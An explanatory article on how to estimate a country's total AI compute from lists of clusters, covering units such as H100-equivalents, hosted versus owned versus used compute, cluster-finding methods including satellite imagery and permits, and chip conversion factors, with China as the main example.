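# Estimating a country's total AI training compute from data on individual clusters

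## What a national total of AI compute counts

AI compute is the capacity to do the arithmetic that trains and runs artificial intelligence models. Nearly all of it comes from specialised processors, called AI chips, which companies and governments install by the thousand in data centres. A national total adds up this capacity for one country. Nobody publishes a complete count of a country's AI chips, so researchers estimate the total. They list the computing sites they can identify, convert each site's capacity to a common unit and allow for the sites they have missed.

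China's AI compute has several correct totals, depending on what is counted. In the first part of ChinaTalk's two-part 2026 estimate, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria arrived at 2.8 million H100-equivalents (H100e), a unit that rates each chip by its speed relative to Nvidia's H100. He gave a 90% chance that the true number is between 1.8 and 4.8 million. About 1 million of the 2.8 million are outside China, in data centres that Chinese companies use over the internet, which leaves 1.8 million inside the country. In the second part, Nick Corvino estimated that Chinese developers dedicate about 128,000 H100e to training. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) added up the individual Chinese sites that they could find and confirm, and reached 110,000 H100e as of March 2025. The Chinese government uses a different unit. In *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*,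 周 and 赵 (2026) reported for the state news agency Xinhua that the industry ministry counted 2,592 EFLOPS of "intelligent computing" capacity at the end of September 2026.

The largest H100e figure is 25 times the smallest, but the figures do not contradict each other, because they cover different things on different dates.

### Chips, clusters and operations

Most of the computation in a neural network is multiplying large grids of numbers. An AI chip has circuits dedicated to that operation and fast memory to supply them with data. Nvidia's H100, Google's TPU and Huawei's Ascend are examples.

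A cluster is a set of AI chips on one campus, networked so that they can work on a single job. Pilz and colleagues, who call such systems AI supercomputers, also considered limiting a cluster to a single building, limiting it to a fixed radius of a few miles, or setting no limit on distance. A single building is too narrow, because chips in neighbouring buildings often work as one machine. Applying the two wider definitions requires exact locations or network plans, which owners rarely publish. A drawback of the campus rule is that it lists campuses separately even when a developer trains a model across several of them, as Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both done.

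The units FLOP and FLOP/s are easily confused. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, while FLOP/s is a speed, the number of operations a machine can perform each second. An H100 has a rated peak of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so an hour at that speed comes to about 7 × 10^18 FLOP. Real training runs fall well short of the peak; Pilz and colleagues assume that chips achieve 40% of their rated arithmetic speed. The EFLOPS used in Chinese official statistics is also a unit of speed, equal to 10^18 FLOP/s, with the final S standing for "per second". The capacity of a country's chips is therefore measured in FLOP/s, and the compute used to train a model is measured in FLOP. Converting between them requires a running time and a utilisation rate.

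A chip's rated speed depends on precision, the number of bits it uses for each value. Fewer bits mean less data to move and simpler arithmetic, so an H100 works about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. Developers trained mostly in 32-bit formats until the 2010s, then moved to 16-bit, and have since moved partly to 8-bit. The ministry announced 2,592 EFLOPS without specifying a precision, which alone leaves a factor of two between possible readings.

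Training and inference put different demands on the same hardware. In training, a developer sets a model's internal values by running enormous numbers of examples through it for weeks or months, on chips that must continually exchange results. In inference, an operator uses the finished model to answer requests. The operator can spread this work over many separate machines, and a chip's memory speed often matters more than its arithmetic speed.

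### Three quantities behind one word

Installed capacity is the combined rated speed of all the AI chips in place, regardless of how they are used. Zakaria's figure of 1.8 million H100e inside China comes closest to this, but it is somewhat high. Zakaria counted the chips that Chinese buyers had acquired and did not subtract those that had since burned out. Some of the rest were probably still in transit or waiting for a building.

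Capacity suited to large training runs is smaller than the national total, because a training run needs many good chips on one fast network. Much of China's hardware does not meet that condition. According to ChinaTalk's *China's weird chip surplus explained*, companies and local governments without technical expertise rushed to buy chips during the AI boom, and many of the chips went into scattered, low-quality data centres. This left the country with a surplus of poor capacity and a shortage of good capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the capacity of one substantial site, Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, at 81,000 H100e as of November 2026. That is under 5% of Zakaria's domestic count, which is months older.

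The third quantity is the number of operations that a country's developers actually perform in training in a year. Corvino estimated it for China, starting from the 2.788 million chip-hours that the Chinese developer DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model and raising that by half on the assumption that Chinese laboratories under-report. He then scaled the figure up to cover the runs and failed experiments of five major laboratories, ten mid-sized ones, five state and military-adjacent bodies, and the makers of video, image and driving models. The total was about 298 million H100e-hours a year, or roughly 8.5 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% of rated 8-bit speed.

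Corvino's 128,000 training chips come from the same sum. Corvino assumed that training clusters are active for about four months of the year and are at work for 80% of the hours in those months, which gives 2,336 hours per chip:

$$\frac{298{,}000{,}000 \text{ H100e-hours}}{2{,}336 \text{ hours per chip}} \approx 128{,}000 \text{ H100e}$$

So the 128,000 is a calculation of how many chips the training would need, not a count from a survey of clusters. If the chips train for eight months instead of four, the same amount of training needs only 64,000. The figure isn't a ceiling either, since a company may own well-networked chips and use them to serve customers. It is only a rough proxy for the second quantity.

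Confusing the quantities produces very large errors. If all of the 2.8 million H100e trained models all year, the total would be 24.5 billion H100e-hours, about 80 times Corvino's estimate of actual training. Corvino's inputs are rough and could be off by a factor of several, but not plausibly by a factor of 80.

### Hosted, owned and used compute

A national total also needs a rule for deciding which chips belong to the nation.

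Hosted compute is all the AI compute inside a country's borders, whoever owns it. It is the most natural total to calculate from a list of clusters, because each cluster has a physical location. Customs records can also be used to estimate it. In *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI, Lucio Melito and Isabel Juniewicz estimate that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes for itself.

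Owned compute belongs to a country's companies and public bodies, wherever the chips are. Epoch AI estimates it by dividing each chip maker's sales among the buyers. The method identifies each buyer's nationality but not where the chips went.

Used compute is what a country's organisations run, on their own chips or on rented ones. It differs from hosted compute by two flows:

*used = hosted − capacity at home that foreigners run + capacity abroad that nationals run*

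Zakaria's 2.8 million is nearly a "used" total for China. It includes the foreign capacity Chinese organisations can access, but does not subtract what foreign customers run inside China. Zakaria expected that American customers could access some of that capacity, but did not estimate how much.

Three awkward cases show how far the definitions diverge.

| Case | Hosted in | Owned by | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
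| ByteDance rents chips from Oracle in Johor, Malaysia | Malaysia | A US company | A Chinese company |
| OpenAI rents chips from Microsoft in the United States | United States | Microsoft | OpenAI |
| Meta builds its Hyperion data centre with outside investors | United States | Meta and the investors | Meta |

The Johor cluster counts towards a different country in each column. A hosted or an owned total for China omits it. That matters because, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), ByteDance and Alibaba seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, which they use remotely. Zakaria doubted that rented chips abroad were much use for large-scale training, because of the delay in communicating with them. That objection looks weak, because the chips in a training run exchange data with each other inside the foreign data centre, and a fraction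 of a second's delay on the line to Beijing does not slow that exchange. Legal limits on sending Chinese users' data abroad are a more likely obstacle.

OpenAI's renting of chips does not change the American total, because OpenAI, the companies it rents from and the sites are all American, but it matters when an analyst divides that total among organisations. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025 and owned almost none of it. Adding that figure to the holdings of Microsoft and Oracle counts the same chips twice. It is also a mistake to credit a laboratory with everything its parent owns. Google rents out a large part of its chips and needs others for its own products, so Epoch AI warns against treating Google's holdings as the compute available to Google DeepMind.

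It can also be unclear which company is using a chip. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own chips for its own customers, and Amazon and Google do the same with Anthropic's. Epoch AI assigns these chips based on who pays for them and who books the revenue. Anthropic pays for the Amazon and Google chips and books all of the revenue, so they count as Anthropic's. OpenAI did not pay for the Microsoft chips and, before 2026, booked only a fifth of the revenue, so they do not count as OpenAI's. This choice changes the estimates for the two companies by roughly 10% to 25%.

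For jointly owned sites, an estimate must define ownership by either financial stake or control. An accountant would split Hyperion by financial stake, which would assign part of it to investors who will never train a model. Epoch AI informally assigns chips to the company that controls them, and advises against using its figures for financial analysis. Control is the better rule for assessing who can build which models. A total of the compute hosted in a country avoids this choice, which is one practical reason to start with it.

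Some governments care about a fourth relation, the nationality of the company that operates the building. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) collected data on 775 data-centre projects outside the United States. They found that American companies operate 18% of the projects, but these tend to be large and make up 48% of the total investment value. Both shares are approximate, because some projects were still plans and the researchers could not identify an operator for 53% of the 775 projects, which account for 36% of the value.

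### Date, minimum size and inference chips

A national total means little without a date because AI compute is growing so fast. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) gave the ministry's official count for the end of June, and the count for the end of September was 19% higher. Two estimates for dates three months apart can therefore differ by that much even if both are correct.

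The date of a total also has to refer to a particular event, such as the sale of the chips or the start of their operation. Chip makers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a firm that assembles servers. Assembly takes time, and installation can add weeks or months. A count of chips sold by a given date therefore includes some that are not yet running in a cluster.

A list of clusters also needs a minimum size, because without one the search would have no clear end. Pilz and colleagues included a system if, when it began operating, it had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system. This threshold rises as leading systems become more powerful. It was below 1,000 H100e until August 2024 and had reached 2,000 by March 2025, so a cluster of 1,500 H100e would qualify if it opened in early 2024 but not if it opened in March 2025. The rule makes sense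 for studying large-scale training, since smaller systems contribute little to it. But a count of chip sales has no minimum size, so any comparison of the two has to account for the small installations that the cluster total leaves out by design.

Whether to count inference chips is the hardest of these choices. The H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules, has about a seventh of the H100's arithmetic speed but very fast memory. By Zakaria's count, Chinese buyers acquired roughly 1.5 million H20s, equivalent to only 224,000 H100e. But on some inference workloads an H20 performs about as well as an H100, so for those workloads the same purchase is equivalent to up to 1.5 million H100s. Pilz and colleagues recommend judging training capacity by FLOP/s and inference capacity by memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory. The two measures are also diverging.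 Jason Li of Epoch AI found in November 2026 that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for 8-bit arithmetic.

Counting every AI chip by its arithmetic speed is more workable than trying to leave inference chips out of the total. Few announcements state what a cluster is for, and owners move hardware between training and inference. Corvino notes that training clusters may be used for inference between runs. The full count can be called installed capacity, and the reduction for training can then be shown as a separate step.

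### Who needs which total

To predict how large a model a country's developers could train, forecasters need an estimate of used compute that counts only chips suited to a large training run, and the growth rate of that compute. Economists more often need hosted compute because they study investment and trade. US Federal Reserve staff (2026) compared countries using Epoch AI's cluster data and treated the Chinese figures as a lower bound because they covered only verified systems.

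Export-control officials need totals for both hosted and used compute. Hosted compute in China, including smuggled chips, shows how well the controls stop hardware at the border. Used compute also includes what Chinese companies rent abroad. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau could restrict such renting through conditions on chip export licences, but the Carnegie Endowment notes that it has not historically used this power. IFP, a Washington think tank, calculated that approving Nvidia's B30A chip for export to China would shrink the American advantage in compute to less than fourfold. Such a ratio changes if the Chinese total already includes a million H100e in other countries.

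A government planning its own capacity starts from hosted compute, then needs to know who operates it and who may use it. Richardson and colleagues point out that building data centres at home does not guarantee control if foreign companies run them. A university researcher may get time on a national supercomputer but none on a private training cluster. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) therefore separates public supercomputers, private clusters and commercial cloud regions, and lists documented facilities without presenting them as national totals. This is defensible where records are sparse, but it doesn't give forecasters and export-control officials the totals they need.

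Someone who does want the number, and starts from individual clusters, proceeds as follows:

1. Decide between hosted, owned and used compute, and set a date and a minimum cluster size.
2. List the known clusters and establish which were operating on that date.
3. Convert each cluster to H100e.
4. Scale up for clusters that the list misses.
5. Check the total against chip supply, official statistics and workloads.
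6. Divide it among firms, laboratories and state bodies.
7. Work out how much of it a single training run could use.
8. Put an error range on the result.

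## Finding the clusters and fixing a date

There is no public register of AI clusters, so an estimator has to build a list from what owners, journalists and local authorities have published. The Top500, a ranking of the world's supercomputers, misses most of the relevant AI compute.

Entry to the Top500 is voluntary and requires the owner to run a benchmark called LINPACK, which times the machine as it solves a large system of linear equations. Running it takes the machine and its engineers away from paying work, so the cloud companies that own many of the largest AI clusters have little reason to enter. Pilz and colleagues add that Chinese owners stopped submitting systems in 2022, presumably to avoid scrutiny and American sanctions. A Chinese total based on the Top500 would therefore effectively end in that year.

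LINPACK is also the wrong test because it uses 64-bit numbers, while AI work runs at 16 bits or fewer. Microsoft's Eagle and Japan's Fugaku score within 30% of each other on LINPACK, but Eagle is nearly seven times as fast at 8 bits because Fugaku has no GPUs (the type of processor Nvidia makes for AI) or other chips built for low precision.

The ranking's one use is to work out how many AI chips a machine has. Entries for machines with AI chips usually give the chip model and the total number of processor cores on those chips. Every chip of a given model has the same number of cores, so dividing the total by the cores per chip gives the number of chips. Pilz and colleagues tested this method on machines whose chip counts they already knew, then applied it to the entries from 2014 to 2024.

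Some research firms, such as SemiAnalysis, sell access to private databases of AI clusters. They usually don't disclose their methods or sources, so outsiders can't check a total based on their data.

### Searching the web for clusters

Pilz and colleagues found most of their other systems through Google. They split the period from January 2019 to March 2025 into consecutive 12-day windows, because a single search for "AI supercomputer" over the whole period would mostly return the same famous machines. In each window they ran nine searches for phrases such as "GPU cluster" and "H100 cluster", and kept the first 10 to 30 results of each. With about 188 windows and up to 160 results per window, this gave some 30,000 results, which led to more than 20,000 different websites. They also searched by country and year, using phrases such as "Albania AI supercomputer".

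A script then passed the text of each page to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. The researchers prompted it to list the name of every cluster in the article, its owner, and the number and type of its chips, and to use a special tag where the article gave no chip information. After merging repeated names, they had about 2,500 candidates.

They used the model's output only as leads, which people checked by hand with extra sources from Perplexity, an AI search service. An Epoch AI staff member then rechecked more than 500 entries, concentrating on very large systems, most of the Chinese ones and any outliers. This division of labour is sensible because people can rule out a false lead in a few minutes, though they will never check a cluster that the search missed.

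Omissions are therefore the main weakness of the method. The only chips named in the search phrases were Nvidia's (V100, A100 and H100), so the searches could find clusters of Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips only through the more general phrases. The researchers partly made up for this with other sources: a dataset of notable AI models, published benchmark results, a marketplace for renting GPUs, industry newsletters and existing lists of Chinese systems. Two Chinese-speaking analysts ran separate searches for China and Hong Kong.

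A candidate then had to meet the two rules from the previous section, a single campus and at least 1% of the speed of the leading system at the time. The researchers compared speeds using each system's fastest rating at 32, 16 or 8 bits. The 1% rule is now too strict for a national total. The largest site in late November 2026 had about 1.5 million H100e, so a new cluster would need almost 15,000 H100e to qualify. According to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025), the public version of the dataset applies a fixed minimum of 1,000 H100e to systems that opened after 2024. That minimum suits a national total much better.

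### From 825 entries to 470

The search and the other sources produced 825 entries. Pilz and colleagues removed 355 of them before calculating any totals.

| Reason for removal | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the definition | 99 | 726 |
| Possible duplicate | 92 | 634 |
| Not on one campus, or unclear | 36 | 598 |
| Existence less than likely | 15 | 583 |
| Planned, not yet operating | 113 | 470 |

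Of the 99 entries outside the definition, 85 were too small. The researchers excluded the other 14 for various reasons, such as deciding that the chips did not qualify as AI chips.

Duplicates arise because news articles may name the same cluster after its owner, its tenant or the nearest town. Pilz and colleagues tried to flag an entry only if they saw more than a 25% chance that it repeated another. Removing entries at this threshold does little harm when studying trends, but it biases a total downwards. An entry with a 30% chance of being a duplicate has a 70% chance of being a separate cluster, so counting it at 70% of its capacity would give a better total than removing it.

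Entries that should stay separate are just as easy to merge by mistake. Epoch AI's current data list one site called OpenAI Stargate Abilene, where Oracle owns the chips, and another called Crusoe Abilene Expansion, where Microsoft owns them. Both are in Abilene, Texas, and both involve Crusoe, so an analyst could easily take them for one site.

The campus filter suits the study of training clusters but not a national total. Chips on three campuses in one province are still in the country, even if nobody can use them as a single machine. For a count of hosted compute, most of those 36 entries should go back in, after a check that the list doesn't also include their individual campuses. (In another passage Pilz and colleagues give 28 such entries, not 36.)

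Even a carefully kept database needs this kind of check. The table that Epoch AI published in June 2026 with its analysis of the largest data centres includes rows for a site named "TEST for cooling quantities", whose dates and capacities exactly match those of Google's Omaha site. Anyone who summed the table would have counted about 140,000 H100e twice, more than the whole Chinese total in the 2025 dataset.

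### Problems with Chinese sources

Chinese announcements often omit the type and number of chips. Many give a computing speed instead, but not the numerical precision it refers to. A centre announced at 1 EFLOPS is equivalent to about 500 H100s if the figure is for 8-bit operations, or about 1,000 if it is for 16-bit operations.

Chinese sources also sometimes give one figure for a whole computing zone, which may contain several separate campuses. An analyst must either treat the zone as one cluster, which exaggerates how large a training run it could support, or exclude it, which omits real compute from the total. Some announcements give only the number of server racks. That number alone is little help in estimating compute, because a rack can hold 72 of Nvidia's newer chips, far fewer older ones, or no AI chips at all.

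Pilz and colleagues found these problems particularly common in China, though they also occur elsewhere. The researchers withheld their method for finding Chinese clusters because Chinese websites cited in earlier public reports were later redacted or replaced with malware. For similar reasons, the public dataset has no names or links for Chinese systems, and Epoch AI rounded the values for those systems to one significant figure.

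This protects the sources but makes the data less precise and harder to check. Rounding turns 14,900 H100e into 10,000 and 15,000 into 20,000, so a single entry can be off by a third. These errors partly cancel in a sum. Without names or links, outside researchers also can't check the Chinese entries for duplicates or update them, although Epoch AI may give trusted researchers the full data.

### Satellite images, permits and power

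Epoch AI has since retired the dataset and directs users to its Frontier Data Centers database, now called AI data centers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* presented the new database in November 2025. The database covers fewer sites, 99 in late November 2026, but in far more detail.

The first lead on a site is still usually a piece of text, such as a company announcement, a news story, a social media post or an entry in the older dataset. Epoch AI's analysts now then locate the site on satellite images and follow its construction. When they learned that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they scanned images of the county until they found a large area of freshly cleared land with buildings on it. The buildings matched those of an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana. The analysts find some sites by accident. While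 looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in Ohio, they came across sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

From above, a data centre looks much like a warehouse or a factory. Three features together give it away:

- **Cooling equipment.** AI chips produce so much heat that the cooling units usually stand outside, on the roof or around the walls. They are rectangular boxes with fans on top.
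- **Backup generators.** These are usually diesel engines in a row along the side of the building, sometimes with visible exhaust stacks.
- **A substation.** In the United States this is typically an open slab with electrical equipment and cables. In China it is often inside a building, with only the cables showing.

Cooling also helps distinguish AI buildings from ordinary ones. At Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia, builders began clearing land for three zones on the same day in October 2023. Only two of the zones later had the cooling capacity that AI work requires, so Epoch AI counts no AI compute in the third.

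Permits contain details that images don't show. Backup generators pollute the air, so an American data centre normally needs an air-quality permit, which lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Their combined capacity is often close to the site's peak power, but is increasingly well below it at the largest AI sites. Permit applications may also include blueprints, the owner's name and the number of planned buildings. Some grid operators also publish the large new loads they expect to connect.

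Analysts seldom know how many chips a site contains, but they can estimate the number from the electricity available to run them. Epoch AI estimates power from the cooling equipment. At Google's Omaha site, its analysts counted seven cooling towers on one building, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow through the towers, as given in a permit, implies almost exactly the same capacity. The method fails if analysts misidentify the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI's analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

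For that reason the analysts compare as many sources as they can. They had six for the power of each building at Stargate Abilene, including direct reports, cooling equipment and chip counts. The resulting estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and the analysts settled on 147 MW. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* likewise recommends satellite images as an independent check, on the grounds that permits and company publications are not reliable enough alone. It isn't an outside test of the method, though, because it builds on Epoch AI's project, which its author worked on.

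Satellite images can also miss large clusters. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Sites under 100 MW get less news coverage, but together they may hold a significant amount of compute. Permit documents are harder to obtain in many countries than in the United States.

Most of the sites in the database are American. Epoch AI estimates that the database covers 46% of the world's operating AI compute as of 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Epoch AI's analysis *Largest AI Data Center* put coverage at 26% at the end of March. This increase can mislead anyone measuring growth, because coverage rose by a factor of 1.8, and the total for the listed sites would have risen by the same factor even if nobody had installed any new chips.

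The new dataset also uses a different definition from the old one. Epoch AI now defines a data centre as a group of buildings, usually less than 10 km apart, that share a chip owner or facility operator, and doesn't require a network between them. That is fine for a national total, but some of these sites may not be clusters in the sense of machines that can work on one job.

The new records are better suited to estimating the compute a country hosts than the compute it uses. According to Epoch AI's documentation, from when the database had 96 sites, every site had a country listed, 90% had a chip owner and 74% had a user. Some of the names are labelled "speculative". Estimating the compute a country uses therefore requires guessing the user of about a quarter of the sites.

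### Announcement, sale and operation

To total the compute operating on a given day, an analyst needs to know how much of each site was running by then. Pilz and colleagues rarely had that information, so in most cases they used the date someone first reported that a system existed, which they expected to be a few weeks to a few months late. If the average delay is two months and capacity grows by a factor of 2.6 each year, the total for any particular day is about 15% too low.

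Announcements can also come long before a cluster is running. TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in September that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia. The timing depends on how many chips Huawei can make. Judging by Epoch AI's projections for the same chip at Horinger, the installation would provide nearly 80,000 H100e, about as much as the whole Horinger site today. The chips shouldn't be counted in a total for 2026 until they are running. Even then, they wouldn't belong in a count of training chips, because DeepSeek intends to use them for inference.

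A finished building may also not be operating yet. In February 2025, Horinger had one complete building and a second that lacked only some cooling towers. Epoch AI first judged the first building to be operating in June 2025, under four months later, and the second in May 2026, after almost 15 months. Its evidence was coloured streaks around the cooling fans. A satellite camera records different colours at slightly different moments, so spinning fans leave streaks that stationary ones do not. For the second building, the analysts also noted cars parked at the front.

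These signs show that a building is operating, but not that it is full of equipment. To allow for empty racks, Epoch AI multiplies the capacity of the Horinger buildings by about 76%, the reported rack occupancy for the surrounding development zone. At other sites, drone video and thermal images sometimes show whether equipment is running.

Official filings are useful, but their in-service dates tend to be too early. In March 2026 the third and fourth buildings at Stargate Abilene looked complete, and according to a regulatory filing the fourth was due to be in service. Few cars were parked beside them, so Epoch AI continued to count only two buildings, or about 255,000 H100e. Its figure did not reach 510,000 until late May, so counting all four buildings in March would have doubled the estimate of the site's capacity two months too soon.

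A count of chip sales, such as Epoch AI's, exceeds the compute in use. Epoch AI assumes a delay of one quarter between sale and deployment in its site estimates. With annual growth of 2.6 to 3.3 times, that delay alone makes the stock of chips sold 27% to 35% larger than the stock in use.

The delay also affects which chips an analyst assigns to a site. If the owner hasn't disclosed the chip type, Epoch AI infers it from what the owner was buying a quarter before the site opened. For example, it assigns Nvidia's B200 to a Microsoft site that opened by the second quarter of 2025. A wrong opening date can therefore lead to the wrong chip and the wrong capacity estimate.

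### Upgrades and retired chips

Clusters grow after they open. In the older dataset, Epoch AI created a new entry when an upgrade raised a cluster's performance by more than 20% or replaced most of its chips, and linked the new entry to the old one. Adding up the entries without using these links would count upgraded clusters twice. Pilz and colleagues stopped counting each old entry from the date of the new one.

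The newer database has several dated records for each site, about six on average, which makes the mistake even easier to make. Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI site in Memphis, appears with 100,000 H100e in September 2024, 200,000 in February 2025 and 280,000 in July 2025. Adding these gives 580,000, about twice the most the site ever had. The correct figure is the latest one on or before the chosen date. The highest figure up to that date can be too high, since the record for Colossus 1 falls to 210,000 in September 2025 before returning to 280,000 in November.

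Retired chips are a smaller problem. Epoch AI puts the typical life of an Nvidia chip at three to six years. If a country's stock has grown 2.6 times a year, its stock three years ago was less than 6% of what it has now, so scrapping all of those older chips would hardly change the total. The allowance for retired chips needs to be larger where growth is slower, because at 1.5 times a year, chips more than three years old could account for up to 30% of the total.

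That calculation depends on when the chips were installed, which may be years after that chip model first went on sale. In earlier Epoch AI data on Nvidia chips, older generations tended to fall below half of cumulative computing power only about four years after they were introduced.

### Planned sites that slip

Planned capacity doesn't belong in a total for today, but forecasters need it, and it tends to end up in lists. Horinger, in China, has 81,000 H100e, and Epoch AI expects 141,000 by early 2028. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* gives 123,000 for another site in Inner Mongolia and projects 388,000 for the third quarter of 2027. Together the two sites have 204,000 H100e now and 529,000 in the projections, so an analyst who counted the projections as current capacity would get a total 2.6 times too large.

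Epoch AI includes a planned site only if construction has started and the project has a significant chance of completion. Even so, its projections from June 2026 had mixed success by late November.

| Site | Projected in June (H100e) | Late November (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 1.0 million by 1 November | 1.02 million |
| Meta Prometheus | 1.0 million by 1 October | 770,000 |
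| Colossus 2 | 1.1 million by 1 July | 1.48 million |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | 990,000 by 15 November | under 770,000 |

The last figure is inferred from the fact that Cedar Rapids was not among the five largest sites in late November, when the fifth had 769,000 H100e. Either the opening was delayed or Epoch AI reduced its estimate of the site's size. The four sites were projected to have a total of 4.1 million H100e and actually had between 3.3 and 4.0 million. Those errors are modest, but the projections covered only five months and sites where construction was well under way. Longer projections can be further off. Microsoft, for example, paused the second phase of its Wisconsin site in January 2025.

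The current figures also change. A late-November version of the database had 96 sites and put Colossus 2 at 1.11 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's summary from that time. A slightly later version had 99 sites and put Colossus 2 at 1.48 million. The increase for that one site is more than three times the whole Chinese total from 2025. Anyone who publishes a national figure should keep a copy of the data and state the download date.

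### Bringing an old list up to date

If a list is out of date, an analyst can adjust it for growth. When capacity grows by a factor of *g* each year, a list that is *m* months old needs multiplying by

$$g^{m/12}$$

According to Epoch AI's chip data, the world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. Over six months, the factor is the square root of 3.3, or about 1.8. If a list of clusters added up to 1 million H100e in June, growth at that rate would bring the total to about 1.8 million in December.

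Growth has slowed, however. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, capacity grew 2.6 times in the latest year, which lowers the six-month factor to 1.6. Growth in the capacity added each quarter has also fallen, from roughly 6 times a year in 2023, according to Epoch AI, to 2.5 times a year since 2024.

A country's compute may also grow at a different rate from the world's. China's official count rose 19% in the third quarter of 2026, a rate that would double it in a year. This is only one quarter of data, and the statistic's definition is unclear, but it suggests that applying a global growth rate to a list of Chinese clusters could overcorrect it.

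| Age of list | Growth of 2.0× a year | Growth of 2.6× a year | Growth of 3.3× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 12 months | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| 21 months | 3.4 | 5.3 | 8.1 |

The choice of growth rate makes little difference when a list is a few months old, but it matters a lot over the 21 months from March 2025 to December 2026. Depending on the rate, Pilz and colleagues' 110,000 H100e for China grows to between 370,000 and 890,000, before adjusting for clusters they missed. It is better to search again than to extrapolate from a list that old.

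An analyst must also avoid correcting for growth twice. The older dataset covered an estimated 10% to 20% of the compute that existed in early 2025, so dividing its compute by that share gives a total for early 2025, which still needs the growth factor. The 46% figure for the newer database is already a share of the compute operating in December 2026, so a total based on it needs no growth factor.

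## Converting clusters to one unit

A list of clusters mixes chips of very different speeds, and for many sites it has no chip count, only a power capacity or a price. To add the entries together, analysts convert each one to H100-equivalents. Epoch AI and ChinaTalk both use this formula:

$$\text{H100e} = \text{number of chips} \times \frac{\text{rated 8-bit speed of the chip}}{1{,}979 \text{ TFLOP/s}}$$

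A chip's factor is the number of H100s it is equivalent to, calculated by dividing the chip's 8-bit rating by the H100's. If an analyst has only a 16-bit rating for the chip, the divisor has to be the H100's 16-bit rating, about 989 TFLOP/s (trillion operations per second). Epoch AI's report on Huawei's chip production uses 989 for the Ascend 910C, which has no native support for 8-bit floating-point numbers.

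| Chip | H100e per chip | Chips needed for 10,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 0.32 | 32,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 67,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2.5 | 4,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.66 | 15,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 0.34 | 30,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.77 | 13,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 0.5 | 20,000 |

The factors for the A100, the H20 and the two 910s are Zakaria's H100e totals divided by his chip counts. His figures give lower factors for most other Chinese chips, for example 0.26 for Cambricon's, 0.15 for Alibaba's and 0.13 for Baidu's.

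A newer chip does not always have a higher conversion factor. The 950DT is Huawei's latest chip, but it has about two thirds of the 910C's arithmetic speed. Huawei shrank the two pieces of silicon that do the computing from about 665 to 400 square millimetres each. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably did this because smaller pieces contain fewer manufacturing defects.

### Mismatched ratings

The most common error is to divide a speed at one precision by the H100's rating at another. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 has 384 Ascend 910C chips, and Tom's Hardware gives its 16-bit speed as 300 PFLOP/s (300,000 TFLOP/s). Dividing by 989, the H100's 16-bit rating in TFLOP/s, gives 303 H100e, or 0.79 per chip, close to the factor in the table. Dividing by the 8-bit rating of 1,979 gives only 152 H100e. Dividing an 8-bit speed by the 16-bit rating doubles the result instead.

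Ratings that assume sparsity cause a similar error. Nvidia's chips since the A100 can skip half of the multiplications if two of every four values are zero, and Nvidia often advertises the doubled speed that results. Developers rarely train models this way, so the formula needs the "dense" rating, which doesn't assume sparsity. The mistake is especially easy to make with the H100, because its 16-bit rating with sparsity equals its dense 8-bit rating of 1,979 TFLOP/s. If someone uses a sparse rating for another chip and the dense one for the H100, the other chip's factor will double, so that a B200, for example, would count as five H100s.

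*NeutronSparse* (2026), a paper on software for Huawei's chips, seems to contain an error of this kind. It compares the Ascend 910B at 280 TFLOP/s with the H100 at 1,600. The memory speed it gives for the H100 matches the plug-in card version, which *AscendFHE* (2026) lists at 756 TFLOP/s for 16 bits and 1,513 for 8 bits. The 1,600 is therefore probably a sparse or an 8-bit rating, while the 280 is a dense 16-bit one. On matching ratings, the 910B has 0.37 times the card's speed, rather than the 0.18 implied by the paper's figures. The paper also divides each chip's measured speed by its rating, and concludes that the 910B running the paper's software is 1.64 times as efficient as the H100 running Nvidia's standard library. With the H100's dense 16-bit rating, that ratio falls to about 0.8.

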